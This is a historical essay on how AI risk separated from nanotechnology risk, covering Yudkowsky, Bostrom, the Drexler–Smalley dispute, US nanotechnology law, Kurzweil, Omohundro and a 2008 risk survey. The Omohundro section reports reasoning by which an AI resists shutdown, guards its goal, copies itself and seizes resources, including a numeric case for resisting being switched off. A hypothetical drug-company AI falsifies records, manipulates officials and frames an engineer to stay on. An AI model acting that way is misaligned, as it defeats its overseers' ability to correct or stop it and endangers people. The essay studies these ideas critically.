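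- People will eventually develop both superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology.
- Each could destroy humanity when it arrives.
- A superintelligence with good goals would make nanotechnology much safer.
- Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

If all four are true, superintelligence should come first. Suppose that *a* is the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity, *n* is the chance that nanotechnology does so if it comes first, and *m* is the chance that it does so with a good superintelligence already there to help. The chance of surviving both is

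(1 − *n*) × (1 − *a*) if nanotechnology comes first, and

(1 − *a*) × (1 − *m*) if superintelligence comes first.

The factor (1 − *a*) appears in both chances of survival, so superintelligence should come first whenever *m* is smaller than *n*, however dangerous superintelligence is. This is why Yudkowsky could call the relative safety of AI beside the point. With *a* at 20%, *n* at 50% and *m* at zero, building superintelligence first raises the chance of survival from 40% to 80%.

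Bostrom saw one possible exception to the fourth premise. Nanotechnology would greatly help with uploading, so anyone who thought it important for the first superintelligence to be an uploaded human might want nanotechnology first. Yudkowsky's plan for a crude AI on very fast computers supports the opposite order. If nanotechnology made it possible to build a superintelligence by brute force, it would make AI more dangerous, which would strengthen the case for building AI first.

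More seriously, Yudkowsky used this argument about order to justify speed. Hurrying can make AI more dangerous, so *a* need not be the same in both cases. If *h* is the chance of disaster from a hurried superintelligence, hurrying is worthwhile only when (1 − *h*) × (1 − *m*) is greater than (1 − *n*) × (1 − *a*). In the example above, *h* could rise to nearly 60% before hurrying became a mistake. If *n* were only 5%, however, hurrying would be a mistake once *h* reached 24%, four points above the original risk. If AI would have come first anyway, hurrying only adds danger.

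The case for speed depended on nanotechnology being both close and very dangerous. By the end of 2015, no one had built an assembler, let alone fought a war with them. Yudkowsky's date for AI was also too early, but AI kept advancing and was soon well ahead of nanotechnology without his plan. People who rushed in 2000 to meet his deadline would have taken extra risks to beat a technology that had barely begun to develop. It would be unfair to expect anyone to have known this in 1999, but Yudkowsky knew that he couldn't describe how nanotechnology would develop, and he could have given that more weight.

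The case for speed also required that a hurried AI be reasonably safe. In 1999 Yudkowsky relied partly on the idea that great intelligence might bring benevolence. By 2001 he relied on Friendliness adding fairly little to the work of building an AI. He gave up both positions over the next few years, as he and his institute became more cautious. He later wrote on his website that he considered everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes all the forecasts and plans described here. His retraction doesn't refute the argument about order, which Bostrom made separately and which should be judged on its premises.

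Slowing nanotechnology and leaving AI alone could also have brought AI first. Differential technological development allows for this, and it would not have made AI any more dangerous. Yudkowsky argued that accelerating a favoured technology almost always works better than obstructing another, because a few supporters can do it without controlling anyone else. He may be right about what a small institute can achieve, but that is no reason to think that the accelerated AI will be safe.

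In his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom still wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, but he gave much more attention to how the timing of its arrival would affect its safety. If it arrived later, people would have more time to work out how to control it. He distinguished risks that build up over time, such as asteroid strikes, from risks that come with a transition, such as the creation of superintelligence. Faster technological progress reduces the risk from asteroids because society spends fewer years unable to deflect them, but it can make a transition more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare.

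The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought nobody yet knew enough to make a fully Friendly AI. According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, he proposed an "AI Nanny" with only "mildly superhuman intelligence" and surveillance powers. It would protect people from existential risks such as nanotechnology and delay other AI systems until people had solved the safety problems. But a machine that could watch the whole world and hold back other AI systems would be dangerous if its goals were wrong, so its makers would first need to solve a good part of the safety problem.

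People who now say that AI should arrive quickly because it will protect us from other dangers are making much the same argument, usually without nanotechnology. An engineered pandemic fits the argument better than grey goo did, since pathogens already exist and copy themselves. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom compared the arrival of a finished superintelligence with the arrival of a finished weapon. If AI improves in stages, systems well short of superintelligence may help someone design a pathogen before any system can protect everybody from it, and hurrying would bring that danger sooner too. Governments also don't have to wait for superintelligence to fund many of the defences, including the vaccines, protective equipment and sensors on Bostrom's 2002 list.

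## Nanotechnology policy and public alarm, 2002 to 2006

While Yudkowsky and Bostrom were working out which dangerous technology should come first, US officials were proposing to speed up nearly all of them together. In *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report commissioned by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce, Roco and Bainbridge (2002) argued for combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, a list that people soon shortened to NBIC. They saw a single opportunity in nearly the same technologies that Joy had considered a single danger. Biotechnology includes genetics, and information technology and cognitive science cover most of what he meant by intelligent machines.

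*When brains meet computer brawn* (Frauenheim, 2002), a CNET story, described some of the possibilities raised in the 405-page report. If governments invested properly, people might within the century link their brains into a global collective intelligence, live well beyond 100, and upload parts of their personalities to a network. The report also suggested that intelligent machines might create enough wealth within fifty years to feed, clothe and house everyone in the world. The Extropians had discussed such ideas on their email list for a decade before they appeared in this official report.

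Joy grouped his technologies because their products could copy themselves. Roco and Bainbridge grouped their four fields because of "the unity of nature", the idea that all four deal with the same matter at the smallest scale, so better tools in one should help the others. That is a good reason to fund the fields together, but it is also a reason to expect that progress in one could make another more dangerous. Roco and Bainbridge addressed this risk by asking for "proper attention to ethical issues and societal needs".

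Nanotechnology already had a federal programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, announced in 2000. The Congressional Research Service (2016) describes the field as work on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which includes sunscreens, stain-resistant trousers and computer chips. Drexler had used "nanotechnology" to mean assemblers in the 1980s. He now called his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion, but most people did not adopt that term. As a result, ordinary materials research attracted both the excitement and the fear about Drexler's machines.

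### *Prey*, the ETC Group and Prince Charles

Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, brought the fear to a mass audience and combined all three of Joy's technologies. A company in the Nevada desert loses control of a swarm of flying nanomachines, which are made with the help of engineered bacteria and steered by software modelled on predators. Within days, the swarm evolves to hunt people.

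The ETC Group, a small campaigning organisation based in Canada, used its own name, BANG, for the converging fields of bits, atoms, neurons and genes. In early 2003 it called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The group worried about replicators in the longer term, but its immediate complaint was that manufacturers were already selling products containing extremely small particles that hardly anyone had tested. *When small is not always beautiful*, an August 2004 article, describes campaigners who were concerned about possible damage to human cells and tissues and demanded a global moratorium on nanotechnology until people understood it better.

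The recent dispute over genetically modified crops helps to explain why governments listened. The ETC Group, under an earlier name, had campaigned against sterile seeds, which it named "terminator" seeds. Scientists and ministers had watched the European revolt against modified food, and in the summer of 2003 the British government was still holding a national debate on whether to allow the crops. Many officials concluded that they should test and consult early on the next technology.

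This advice is sensible for a product that a company is about to sell, but much less useful for a machine that nobody can build, because there is nothing to test. Anyone preparing for a repeat of the crop dispute therefore had good reason to focus on particles, and scientists who depended on public goodwill had good reason to keep grey goo out of the discussion.

Prince Charles, a well-known opponent of genetically modified crops, drew British newspapers to the subject in the spring of 2003. Prost (2004), in *Nanosciences et nanotechnologies possibilités et incertitudes*, a bulletin from the French embassy in London, wrote that the prince had read *Prey* and raised the possibility of grey goo destroying life on Earth. In a newspaper article in July 2004, the prince denied ever using the phrase "grey goo" and said that self-replicating robots belonged in science fiction, but he warned that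 nanotechnology without proper supervision could "offer similar upsets" to thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that had caused widespread birth defects. Thalidomide was a toxic product that companies sold too soon, so the comparison fits nanoparticles far better than self-replicating robots.

### The Drexler–Smalley dispute

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared a Nobel prize for discovering the hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes. He was a leading advocate of federal funding for nanoscale research, and he thought that talk of runaway nanobots threatened public support for it. In September 2001 he argued in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, an article in Scientific American, that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive.

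Smalley imagined an assembler that placed a billion atoms a second. It would need about 19 million years to place a mole of atoms, which for carbon weighs 12 grams. One assembler is therefore useless by itself, and Smalley concluded that the idea depends on assemblers that copy themselves. He then made two objections to any such machine, which Finney copied out for an email list in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*:

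- **Fat fingers.** How an atom bonds depends on the exact position of every atom near it, so a machine inserting one atom must control its neighbours too. Smalley supposed that this would take an extra arm for each neighbour. The whole reaction happens in a space about one nanometre across, and the arms also consist of atoms, so they will not all fit.
- **Sticky fingers.** The atom that an arm is carrying will bond to the arm, which will often be unable to release it in the right place.

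Drexler and several colleagues replied later that year that many reactions need only two reactants, one fixed in place and the other on the end of a single tip. They said sticking is a real problem in some reactions, but engineers could choose others. They also objected that Drexler had proposed a million operations a second, not a billion, and that a machine running at Smalley's speed would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. This correction strengthens Smalley's point about numbers, since at the lower speed a single assembler would need 19 billion years to make its 12 grams.

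The best evidence Smalley's critics offered was the ribosome, which Drexler had used as an example in 1986. A ribosome is made of atoms and works in a very small space, yet neither of the problems Smalley raised stops it. If those problems were as fundamental as he believed, cells could not make proteins.

The dispute ended on 1 December 2003 with an exchange of four letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced the letters and named Joy's essay and *Prey* as notable sources of public alarm. Drexler opened by saying that no proposal had contained "Smalley fingers". He argued that an assembler, like an enzyme or a ribosome, would position whole reactive molecules without having to hold each atom inside them.

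Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, which the Foresight Institute counted as a concession. But he asked Drexler where the nanobot would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones. He also argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water. Living things make an enormous variety of substances in water, but they cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. An assembler that worked in water therefore could not build most of modern technology, while a dry one would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

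Drexler answered that conveyors in his factories would carry reactive molecules to small devices, which would press them together at a chosen spot. The factories would contain no enzymes or roaming nanobots. Molecules in a liquid collide at random and may react with the wrong molecule or in the wrong place. A machine that holds them prevents most of these unwanted collisions. Drexler calculated that, with suitable molecules, such devices could carry out about a million steps a second as reliably as the switches in a computer.

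Smalley thought this ignored how reactions happen. When two molecules react, all their atoms have to move along a particular path, and a robot arm controls only a few directions of movement. Pushing the molecules together will produce a reaction, he wrote, but usually not the one you want. You need something much like an enzyme to guide the atoms, and that requires a liquid. He expected the list of reactions that would work reliably without one to be "very, very short".

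Smalley's original argument about fingers fails because it refutes a machine that Drexler had not proposed. His argument about reactions is much better, but neither man could settle it. The answer depends on how many reactions a positioning machine can carry out reliably, and whether those reactions are enough to build another such machine. Drexler had not built a working device to support his calculations, and Smalley relied on his experience as a chemist rather than a proof. The ribosome shows that a molecular machine can follow instructions and build soft molecules in water, but this doesn't settle the question because Drexler wanted to build hard ones without water.

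Smalley and Drexler disagreed less about grey goo than their tone suggested. Smalley said that a self-replicating nanobot was impossible to build, and Drexler was already arguing, as he would with Phoenix in 2004, that there was no need for one. Either claim gave people reason to worry less about accidents. Only Smalley's would also rule out building replicators deliberately, and it was the less well supported of the two.

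Smalley ended by describing a talk he had given to about 700 school students near Houston. He read 30 of the essays they had written beforehand. Nearly half of those students assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about the future. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler was more afraid of false reassurance, which he thought would eventually fail and expose scientists to a public backlash. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, also expected the denial that molecular assembly was feasible to backfire, and predicted that people would be using the technology to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s.

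### Self-replication and superhuman AI in federal law

Two days after the letters appeared, the U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law. It authorised about $3.7 billion for five federal agencies over four years and required the national programme to ensure that ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns were considered as the technology developed. The Act gives two examples of such concerns, the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and its use to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The programme was to address these social concerns through research, work at its new centres, and public discussions such as citizens' panels.

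Another section orders a single study by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The council had to assess whether the responsible development of nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies, and the Act lists six subjects to include:

1. Nanoscale machines that can copy themselves
2. Their release into nature
3. Encryption
4. Technologies for defence
5. The use of nanotechnology to make people more intelligent
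6. Its use in developing AI

The first four items on the list closely match the Foresight Institute's concerns. The list doesn't explain the purpose of encryption, which presumably appears because of the institute's guidelines. Defensive technologies would include Drexler's active shields.

The fears that Joy had publicised entered federal law within four years of his essay, but only as subjects for discussion and study. These clauses prohibit nothing and give nobody the power to stop an experiment. They mention AI only as something that nanotechnology might help to create, so the Act did not address superhuman AI made through better software alone. Joy had made a similar connection when he took news about molecular circuits as a sign that intelligent robots were coming.

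The Act also raises the question of what rules self-replicating machines might need but, oddly, not whether anyone could build one. The feasibility study it orders concerns "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, as water molecules do when water freezes. Nanotechnology Now's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2004) complained that this left out molecular manufacturing, along with its promise and dangers. Yet The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision, not "stain-free nano-pants". If so, Congress was funding materials research in the hope of molecular factories, without having asked its experts whether that research would lead to them.

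The clause on self-replicating machines remained in law after the debate ended. The US Congress later changed the programme's regular review from every three years to every four, but left the one-time study in the US Code.

### From replicators to nanoparticles

In 2003, Britain's science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. The campaign group Corporate Watch (2004) believed he had expected eminent scientists to declare it safe. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), published that July, instead called for immediate research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles and for regulation of people's exposure to them. It discussed self-replicating robots in an annex and did not support a moratorium.

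Corporate Watch thought the report vindicated the critics. A member of the working group, writing in Physics World, welcomed it as common sense after many scare stories. Both could be satisfied because the two academies accepted the campaigners' complaint about particles but gave no support to the story about robots. The academies also described nanoparticles as only a small part of the field, but this qualification mattered less and less as regulators began their work.

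The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology tried to keep molecular manufacturing under discussion. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded the center in December 2002 because they thought that the technology might arrive suddenly and that no government was preparing for it. They worried less about accidents than about an arms race, economic disruption, and controls on molecular factories that were too weak or oppressively strict. Much of what they asked for was research, including on whether such factories would work and how soon somebody might build one.

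The National Research Council did this partly on its own initiative. Its *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) was a chapter of the first review that the Act required. The committee had little difficulty answering Congress's question, because manufacturers already used self-assembly to make materials such as membranes and simple devices such as medical sensors.

The committee then explained why self-assembly alone can't produce anything very complicated. Parts that come together by random motion have no way of correcting mistakes, so errors accumulate. Suppose that each joint goes wrong with probability *p* and that the product has *n* joints. The share of products without a fault is

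(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each joint has a one-in-a-million chance of error, a product with a million joints comes out perfect about 37% of the time, and one with ten million joints about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and factories avoid this by restricting how parts can move and by removing bad parts at each stage.

This led the committee to the broader question of machines that build complex systems with molecular precision. Researchers had already used microscope tips to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and to insert single phosphorus atoms at selected places, though the work was slow and very difficult. The committee saw no fundamental barrier to patterning matter at that scale, but nobody had demonstrated many of the steps that Drexler's factories would need. His calculations used accepted science to show that certain structures could exist, but not how to make them.

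The committee compared this kind of work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and with then-current studies of space elevators. It concluded that the reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency such systems might eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

This was a better answer than either Smalley or Drexler had given. It did not support Smalley's "never", and the committee had evidence against his claim about water, since the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis works in a non-watery environment. But the committee did not endorse Drexler's predictions either, or say when they might come true. Officials worried about runaway replicators learned that the danger had not been ruled out but was not close enough to plan for.

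In *Responsible Development of Nanotechnology* (2006), a National Research Council committee concentrated on health, safety and the environment, and said that ethical and social issues had not been central to its deliberations. Two research teams had put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats and found toxic effects unlike those of carbon black, a sooty powder long used in industry. Publications on the toxicity of such familiar fine particles outnumbered those on engineered nanoparticles by about 100 to 1. The government planned to spend $38.5 million on health, safety and environmental research in fiscal year 2006. Environmental Defense, an American campaign group, wanted at least $100 million a year, about a tenth of the federal nanotechnology budget.

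In 2016, the Congressional Research Service described Congress's main interests in nanotechnology as research funding, international competitiveness, and environmental, health and safety concerns. By then, superhuman AI was no longer prominent in discussions of nanotechnology.

This loss was small, since AI had only been mentioned in a couple of clauses of a nanotechnology law. Attention went to particles for good reasons. Companies were selling them, workers could inhale them, and toxicologists could test them on animals. None of this was true of assemblers or superhuman machines, which did not exist.

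Still, the clause about AI was less fanciful than it looked. Nanotechnology did help people develop more capable AI, though through better chips rather than Drexler's assemblers. The official definition of nanotechnology includes chips with features smaller than 100 nanometres, which the most advanced factories had just begun to make. Today's AI systems run on the much smaller transistors that followed. If the government had taken the clause seriously, it might have started asking what the computing power from better chips would make possible.

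### A warning for AI policy

By 2021, people working on AI policy also appeared to have split, with some concentrating on existing harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others on the dangers of far more capable future systems. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) used nanotechnology to warn both groups. They argued that public quarrels, culminating in the exchange between Drexler and Smalley, had left people with a lasting caricature of nanotechnology and wasted a chance to promote political engagement with its responsible development.

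Stix and Maas contrasted this with two communities that had worked together. Biologists had agreed on common standards at Asilomar, and scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s had helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Stix and Maas feared that politicians would treat a divided AI community as a set of competing interest groups, and that the community's influence would shrink just as the rules were becoming harder to change.

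"Bridging the gap", a 2021 paper on AI policy, proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. It cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries could adopt without sharing a philosophy. In AI, a person worried about biased hiring software and a person worried about superintelligence might both want companies to test their systems before releasing them.

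The history of nanotechnology fits this warning only loosely. Smalley was promoting the technology and thought the future harm was impossible; he was not defending work on present harms against work on future ones. The pressure to study toxicity came mainly from campaigners, toxicologists and regulators, who did not need to take a position on the "fat fingers" argument. Smalley's closest counterpart in AI would be a prominent researcher who insists that superhuman machines cannot exist and that talk about them endangers the field, not someone who studies biased algorithms.

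The timing also weakens the claim that the quarrel did the damage. Congress passed a law that mentioned replicators and superhuman AI while Drexler and Smalley were still arguing. Interest faded afterwards, when researchers had particles to test but no assemblers, and a more united community would have faced the same problem. Neglecting assemblers has done little visible harm so far, since nobody has built one. Neglecting advanced AI would be a more serious mistake, because AI systems kept improving while people argued about them.

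But Drexler and Smalley did miss an opportunity of the kind Stix and Maas describe. In both of his letters, Drexler asked for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. Smalley did not take up the suggestion, although he was sure that molecular manufacturing would not work and had no obvious reason to fear a review. Both men wanted more nanoscale research, and they could have supported a review without agreeing on what it would find. In 2006 the committee recommended experiments that would have tested both men's claims.

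## AI risk becomes a subject of its own, 2003 to 2014

While officials were turning their attention from replicators to nanoparticles, AI began to appear in books about how civilisation might end. Their writers were no longer all transhumanists, and at first they gave AI only a few pages. By 2014 Bostrom had written a whole book about AI, in which self-replication played only a minor part.

### Rees, Posner and the longer lists

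Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. According to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on human extinction, Rees covered AI along with biological weapons, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments. He put civilisation's chance of surviving the next hundred years at perhaps 50%. Beard and Torres think this number has little scientific value but drew attention to the subject, which seems fair, since it was an eminent scientist's hunch.

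In 2004 Richard Posner, an American appeals judge known for applying economics to law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He mentioned superintelligent robots and runaway nanomachines, but concentrated on asteroids, particle accelerators, global warming and bioterrorism. He wanted governments to weigh the cost of each precaution against the expected loss it would prevent, which requires at least a rough probability of the disaster. Astronomers can estimate that probability for asteroids by counting craters and tracking orbits. Nobody had a comparable way to estimate it for superintelligent machines, so Posner could say little about them using this method.

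Rees and Posner also dropped self-replication, Joy's reason for grouping the technologies. They chose dangers by how many people might die, so they included asteroids and particle accelerators. Under that criterion, AI was no more closely related to nanotechnology than to the other dangers on their lists.

### Kurzweil's chain of defences

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil kept Joy's grouping of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics and described the three as overlapping revolutions. But he used "R" to mean strong AI, with or without a robot body, and so avoided one of Joy's mistakes, looking for the danger of AI in physical robots.

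Two years earlier, in an interview excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he had said that defences against all three technologies would grow along with the dangers. In the later book, each technology protects people from the one before. He expected nanobots to defeat engineered viruses in the 2020s, and strong AI eventually to deal with malevolent nanobots. But an "unfriendly" AI would be a greater danger still, and he had no fourth technology to defend against it.

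Kurzweil made a calculation like Freitas's for nanobots, and estimated that an attacker who first spread them thinly around the world could then destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes. He gave no similar estimate for AI. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) found it "puzzling" that the section on dangers described scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI. One likely reason is that anyone who knows a replicator's copying time and food supply can calculate when the food will run out, but no similar calculation predicts what an intelligent machine will do.

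Kurzweil conceded that no purely technical strategy would protect against AI, because "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent measures" that a lesser intelligence devises. He hoped that AI would be so deeply embedded in people's bodies and brains that it would share their values. Hibbard asked which people Kurzweil meant, and expected the wealthy and powerful to come first. He added that nuclear weapons are also under human control, and that nobody thinks this makes regulating them unnecessary.

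Kurzweil's "always" is too strong, since a highly intelligent machine may still fail to escape a well-designed barrier. Hibbard replied more usefully that a machine will get round its safeguards only if it wants to. He proposed designing AI systems that don't want to, and using them to detect and eliminate any that do. He thought this would be very difficult, and nobody knew how to do it, but his proposal shifted the problem from the strength of the barrier to the machine's goals.

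Kurzweil (2024) later gave another reason why the chain has no obvious next link. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, he warned that an AI general enough to thwart an attack could also be used to carry one out. Unlike a vaccine, an AI that understands attacks well enough to stop them is probably also useful as a weapon.

### Capability and motive

Yudkowsky put goals at the centre of the subject in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković published in 2008. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in a draft that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the topic to cite. He made a partial exception for Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which mentioned Good's intelligence explosion in its final chapter and called for more research.

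He complained that people added AI to a picture of the future that already contained flying cars and nanotechnological blood cells, as if it were one more gadget. He wrote that AI "does not belong in the same graph" as progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy, because a tall enough skyscraper doesn't start doing its own engineering. Humans have weak claws and teeth, but they used their intelligence to invent tanks. He thought people who pictured a superintelligence as a professor in a box, good at chess and mathematics, were badly underestimating what intelligence can do.

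He argued that a powerful AI would not necessarily be hostile. He described the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, the argument that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. This argument skips the question of whether the superintelligence would want to bake them. People make the same mistake when they argue that an AI able to wipe out humanity would do so, or that an AI able to cure diseases would cure them.

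A grey goo replicator that can digest a forest will do so unless something stops it. Freitas could therefore predict what would happen from what his machines were able to do, but nobody can do this for an AI without knowing its goal.

Yudkowsky preferred the term "optimization process", which he defined as a system that hits small targets in large search spaces. He compared it to a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can confidently predict that you will reach the airport. If the drive started somewhere else, the turns would be different but the destination would be the same. The analogy suggests that choosing such a system's goal is a more promising way to control it than blocking particular routes to that goal, since it can find others.

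He distinguished two ways of choosing badly: technical failure, where the programmers misunderstand how their own code works, and philosophical failure, where the code works but they have asked for the wrong thing. Neither makes the AI malicious, but an AI indifferent to people would still endanger them because, as he put it, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

Yudkowsky also sorted the possible responses by how many people had to cooperate. A local strategy needs only the people who carry it out, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a unanimous strategy needs everybody. Relinquishment usually needs everybody to cooperate, which he considered impossible. Making the first powerful AI friendly might need only one competent team, if the first AI to pass some threshold of ability determined everyone's future. He thought a sharp jump in AI ability was likely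 but admitted that he had no precise model to support this. If progress were gradual, he thought majoritarian measures such as laws requiring AI researchers to publish their safety plans might be enough.

The difference between the proposed remedies helps to explain why AI risk became a separate field as well as a separate worry. Joy called for treaties and inspectors, and the same diplomats could in principle have dealt with all three technologies. Yudkowsky called for a small number of people to do technical research on machine goals, which would not help with a virus until it succeeded.

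He thought the techniques then in use were unsuitable. Neural networks were opaque, and evolved programs did what their makers wanted only most of the time and only under tested conditions. He feared that researchers would end up with powerful techniques that could not produce a friendly AI unless they redid decades of work. Developers went on to use neural networks anyway, and people still disagree about whether that approach can be made safe.

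### Omohundro's chess robot

Yudkowsky had warned against generalising about what all AIs would want, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro thought one could say quite a lot about it. He presented "The Basic AI Drives" at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis in March 2008. An earlier speaker on military robots had suggested that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. According to the transcript Omohundro put online, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he replied that even a chess robot could be dangerous and that, unless its makers designed it very carefully, it would resist being turned off, break into other computers, copy itself and steal resources.

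He started with a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. Suppose that it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, wasting time and energy without ever becoming better off by its own standards. Omohundro argued that a system able to modify itself would find and remove inconsistencies like this. A mathematical result called the expected utility theorem shows that a consistent agent behaves as if it gave every outcome *o* a score, *U*(*o*), and chose the action *a* with the highest average score:

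*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

where *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, and the sum covers all the outcomes.

Nearly any goal then gives the system reasons to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't pursue the goal afterwards, and to prevent changes to the goal, because its future self would work towards something else. It also has reason to acquire more computing power, energy and money, which usually help. The system would treat barriers to self-improvement as further problems to solve. Omohundro suggested that a system forbidden to alter its own code might build another system to do the calculations for it.

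The robot can have a reason to resist being switched off without fearing death, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it expects to play 1,000 more games if it stays on, and there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off. If it does not resist, it loses 100 games on average. If resisting is sure to work and takes only as much time as 20 games, it should resist. The answer changes if resistance would probably fail and lead the owner to dismantle it, or if its goal gives enough weight to what the owner wants.

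The robot would protect its goal in the same way. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of someone trying to make it value checkers as well as chess. The robot would resist because the change would lead it to play less chess. However, a system that had become very poor might accept payment to adopt a marketer's goals.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled expecting people to accept his point and start working out how to design safe systems. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew understood it easily, but that people in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him.

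*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), by Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research group at Utrecht University, makes a calmer objection: a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the space it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which consider only positions on the board and not whether someone might unplug them. Omohundro's argument applies only to a system that has a model of the wider world, including its own off switch, and can act on it. His chess example made the argument memorable, but it was also easy to criticize.

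The expected utility theorem is also not enough to support his argument, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, even doing nothing. To predict that a machine will seize resources, one must also assume that more resources would help it achieve its goal. That is true of many goals, but a machine whose goal is to win one game and then stop has much less reason to seize them.

Mark Waser, another AI researcher, argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend towards ethical behaviour. Cooperation benefits agents that need each other or can hurt each other. But people were worried about a machine that could safely ignore everybody else, which would not have that reason to behave well.

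### A worm and a planner

In November 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the early internet. So many copies ran at once that thousands of computers slowed to a halt, although the program had no instruction to delete anything.

An AI system could do great harm without ever copying itself. For example, a system on one computer at a drug company might have the goal of getting as many drugs approved as possible. It could alter clinical trial records and work out which officials respond to flattery and which to threats. If an engineer proposed switching it off, it could persuade the managers that the engineer had been stealing. Thousands of patients could die from the drugs.

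The Morris worm did no planning and was dangerous because it multiplied. Anything that slowed the copying would have reduced the damage, as Freitas's limits on heat and sulphur would for nanomachines. The drug company's system is dangerous because of its goal and how well it plans. Slowing its copying would not make it safer, but changing its goal or making it worse at planning might.

A goal-seeking system might well copy itself too, since a second copy could keep pursuing the goal if the first were switched off. Omohundro's robot did so, and *Rational agents have universal drives* treats storing data redundantly and in scattered places as a means to a goal. But copying can also be risky, because a copy with a slightly altered goal would compete with the original for resources. A machine acting to protect its goal would therefore have reason to make copies carefully or not at all, whereas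 bacteria replicate without such restraint.

A perfect rule against self-replication would therefore have stopped Morris's worm but not the drug company's system. The rule would still be useful, because a good planner that can copy itself is harder to stop than one that can't.

The Singularity Institute changed how it introduced itself. In 2000 it had set out to build a superhuman AI before nanotechnology arrived. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins instead with Good's idea of machines that make themselves smarter, and describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from the resulting intelligence explosion.

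### The Oxford survey of 2008

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had established at Oxford in 2005, held a conference on global catastrophic risks from 17 to 20 July 2008. The topics in Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) include nuclear terrorism, comets, pandemics, nanotechnology and the long-term fate of the universe. The organisers passed round an informal survey asking participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are the median answers that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published:

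| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
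| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

Joy's three technologies still dominated the estimates of extinction risk. The medians add up to about 17%, counting nuclear war only as part of all wars. Engineered pandemics, AI and the two kinds of nanotechnology disaster make up three-quarters of that. Participants thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely to cause extinction as a nanotechnology accident, much as Bostrom had ranked deliberate misuse well above grey goo in 2002.

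The median estimate for natural pandemics falls from 60% for a million deaths to 0.05% for extinction, but for AI it is 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction. Respondents who could imagine an AI killing a billion people may have seen no reason why it would stop there. A pandemic runs short of people to infect, but a machine pursuing a goal has no such natural stopping point. This interpretation is tentative because the medians come from separate questions and may reflect different people's answers.

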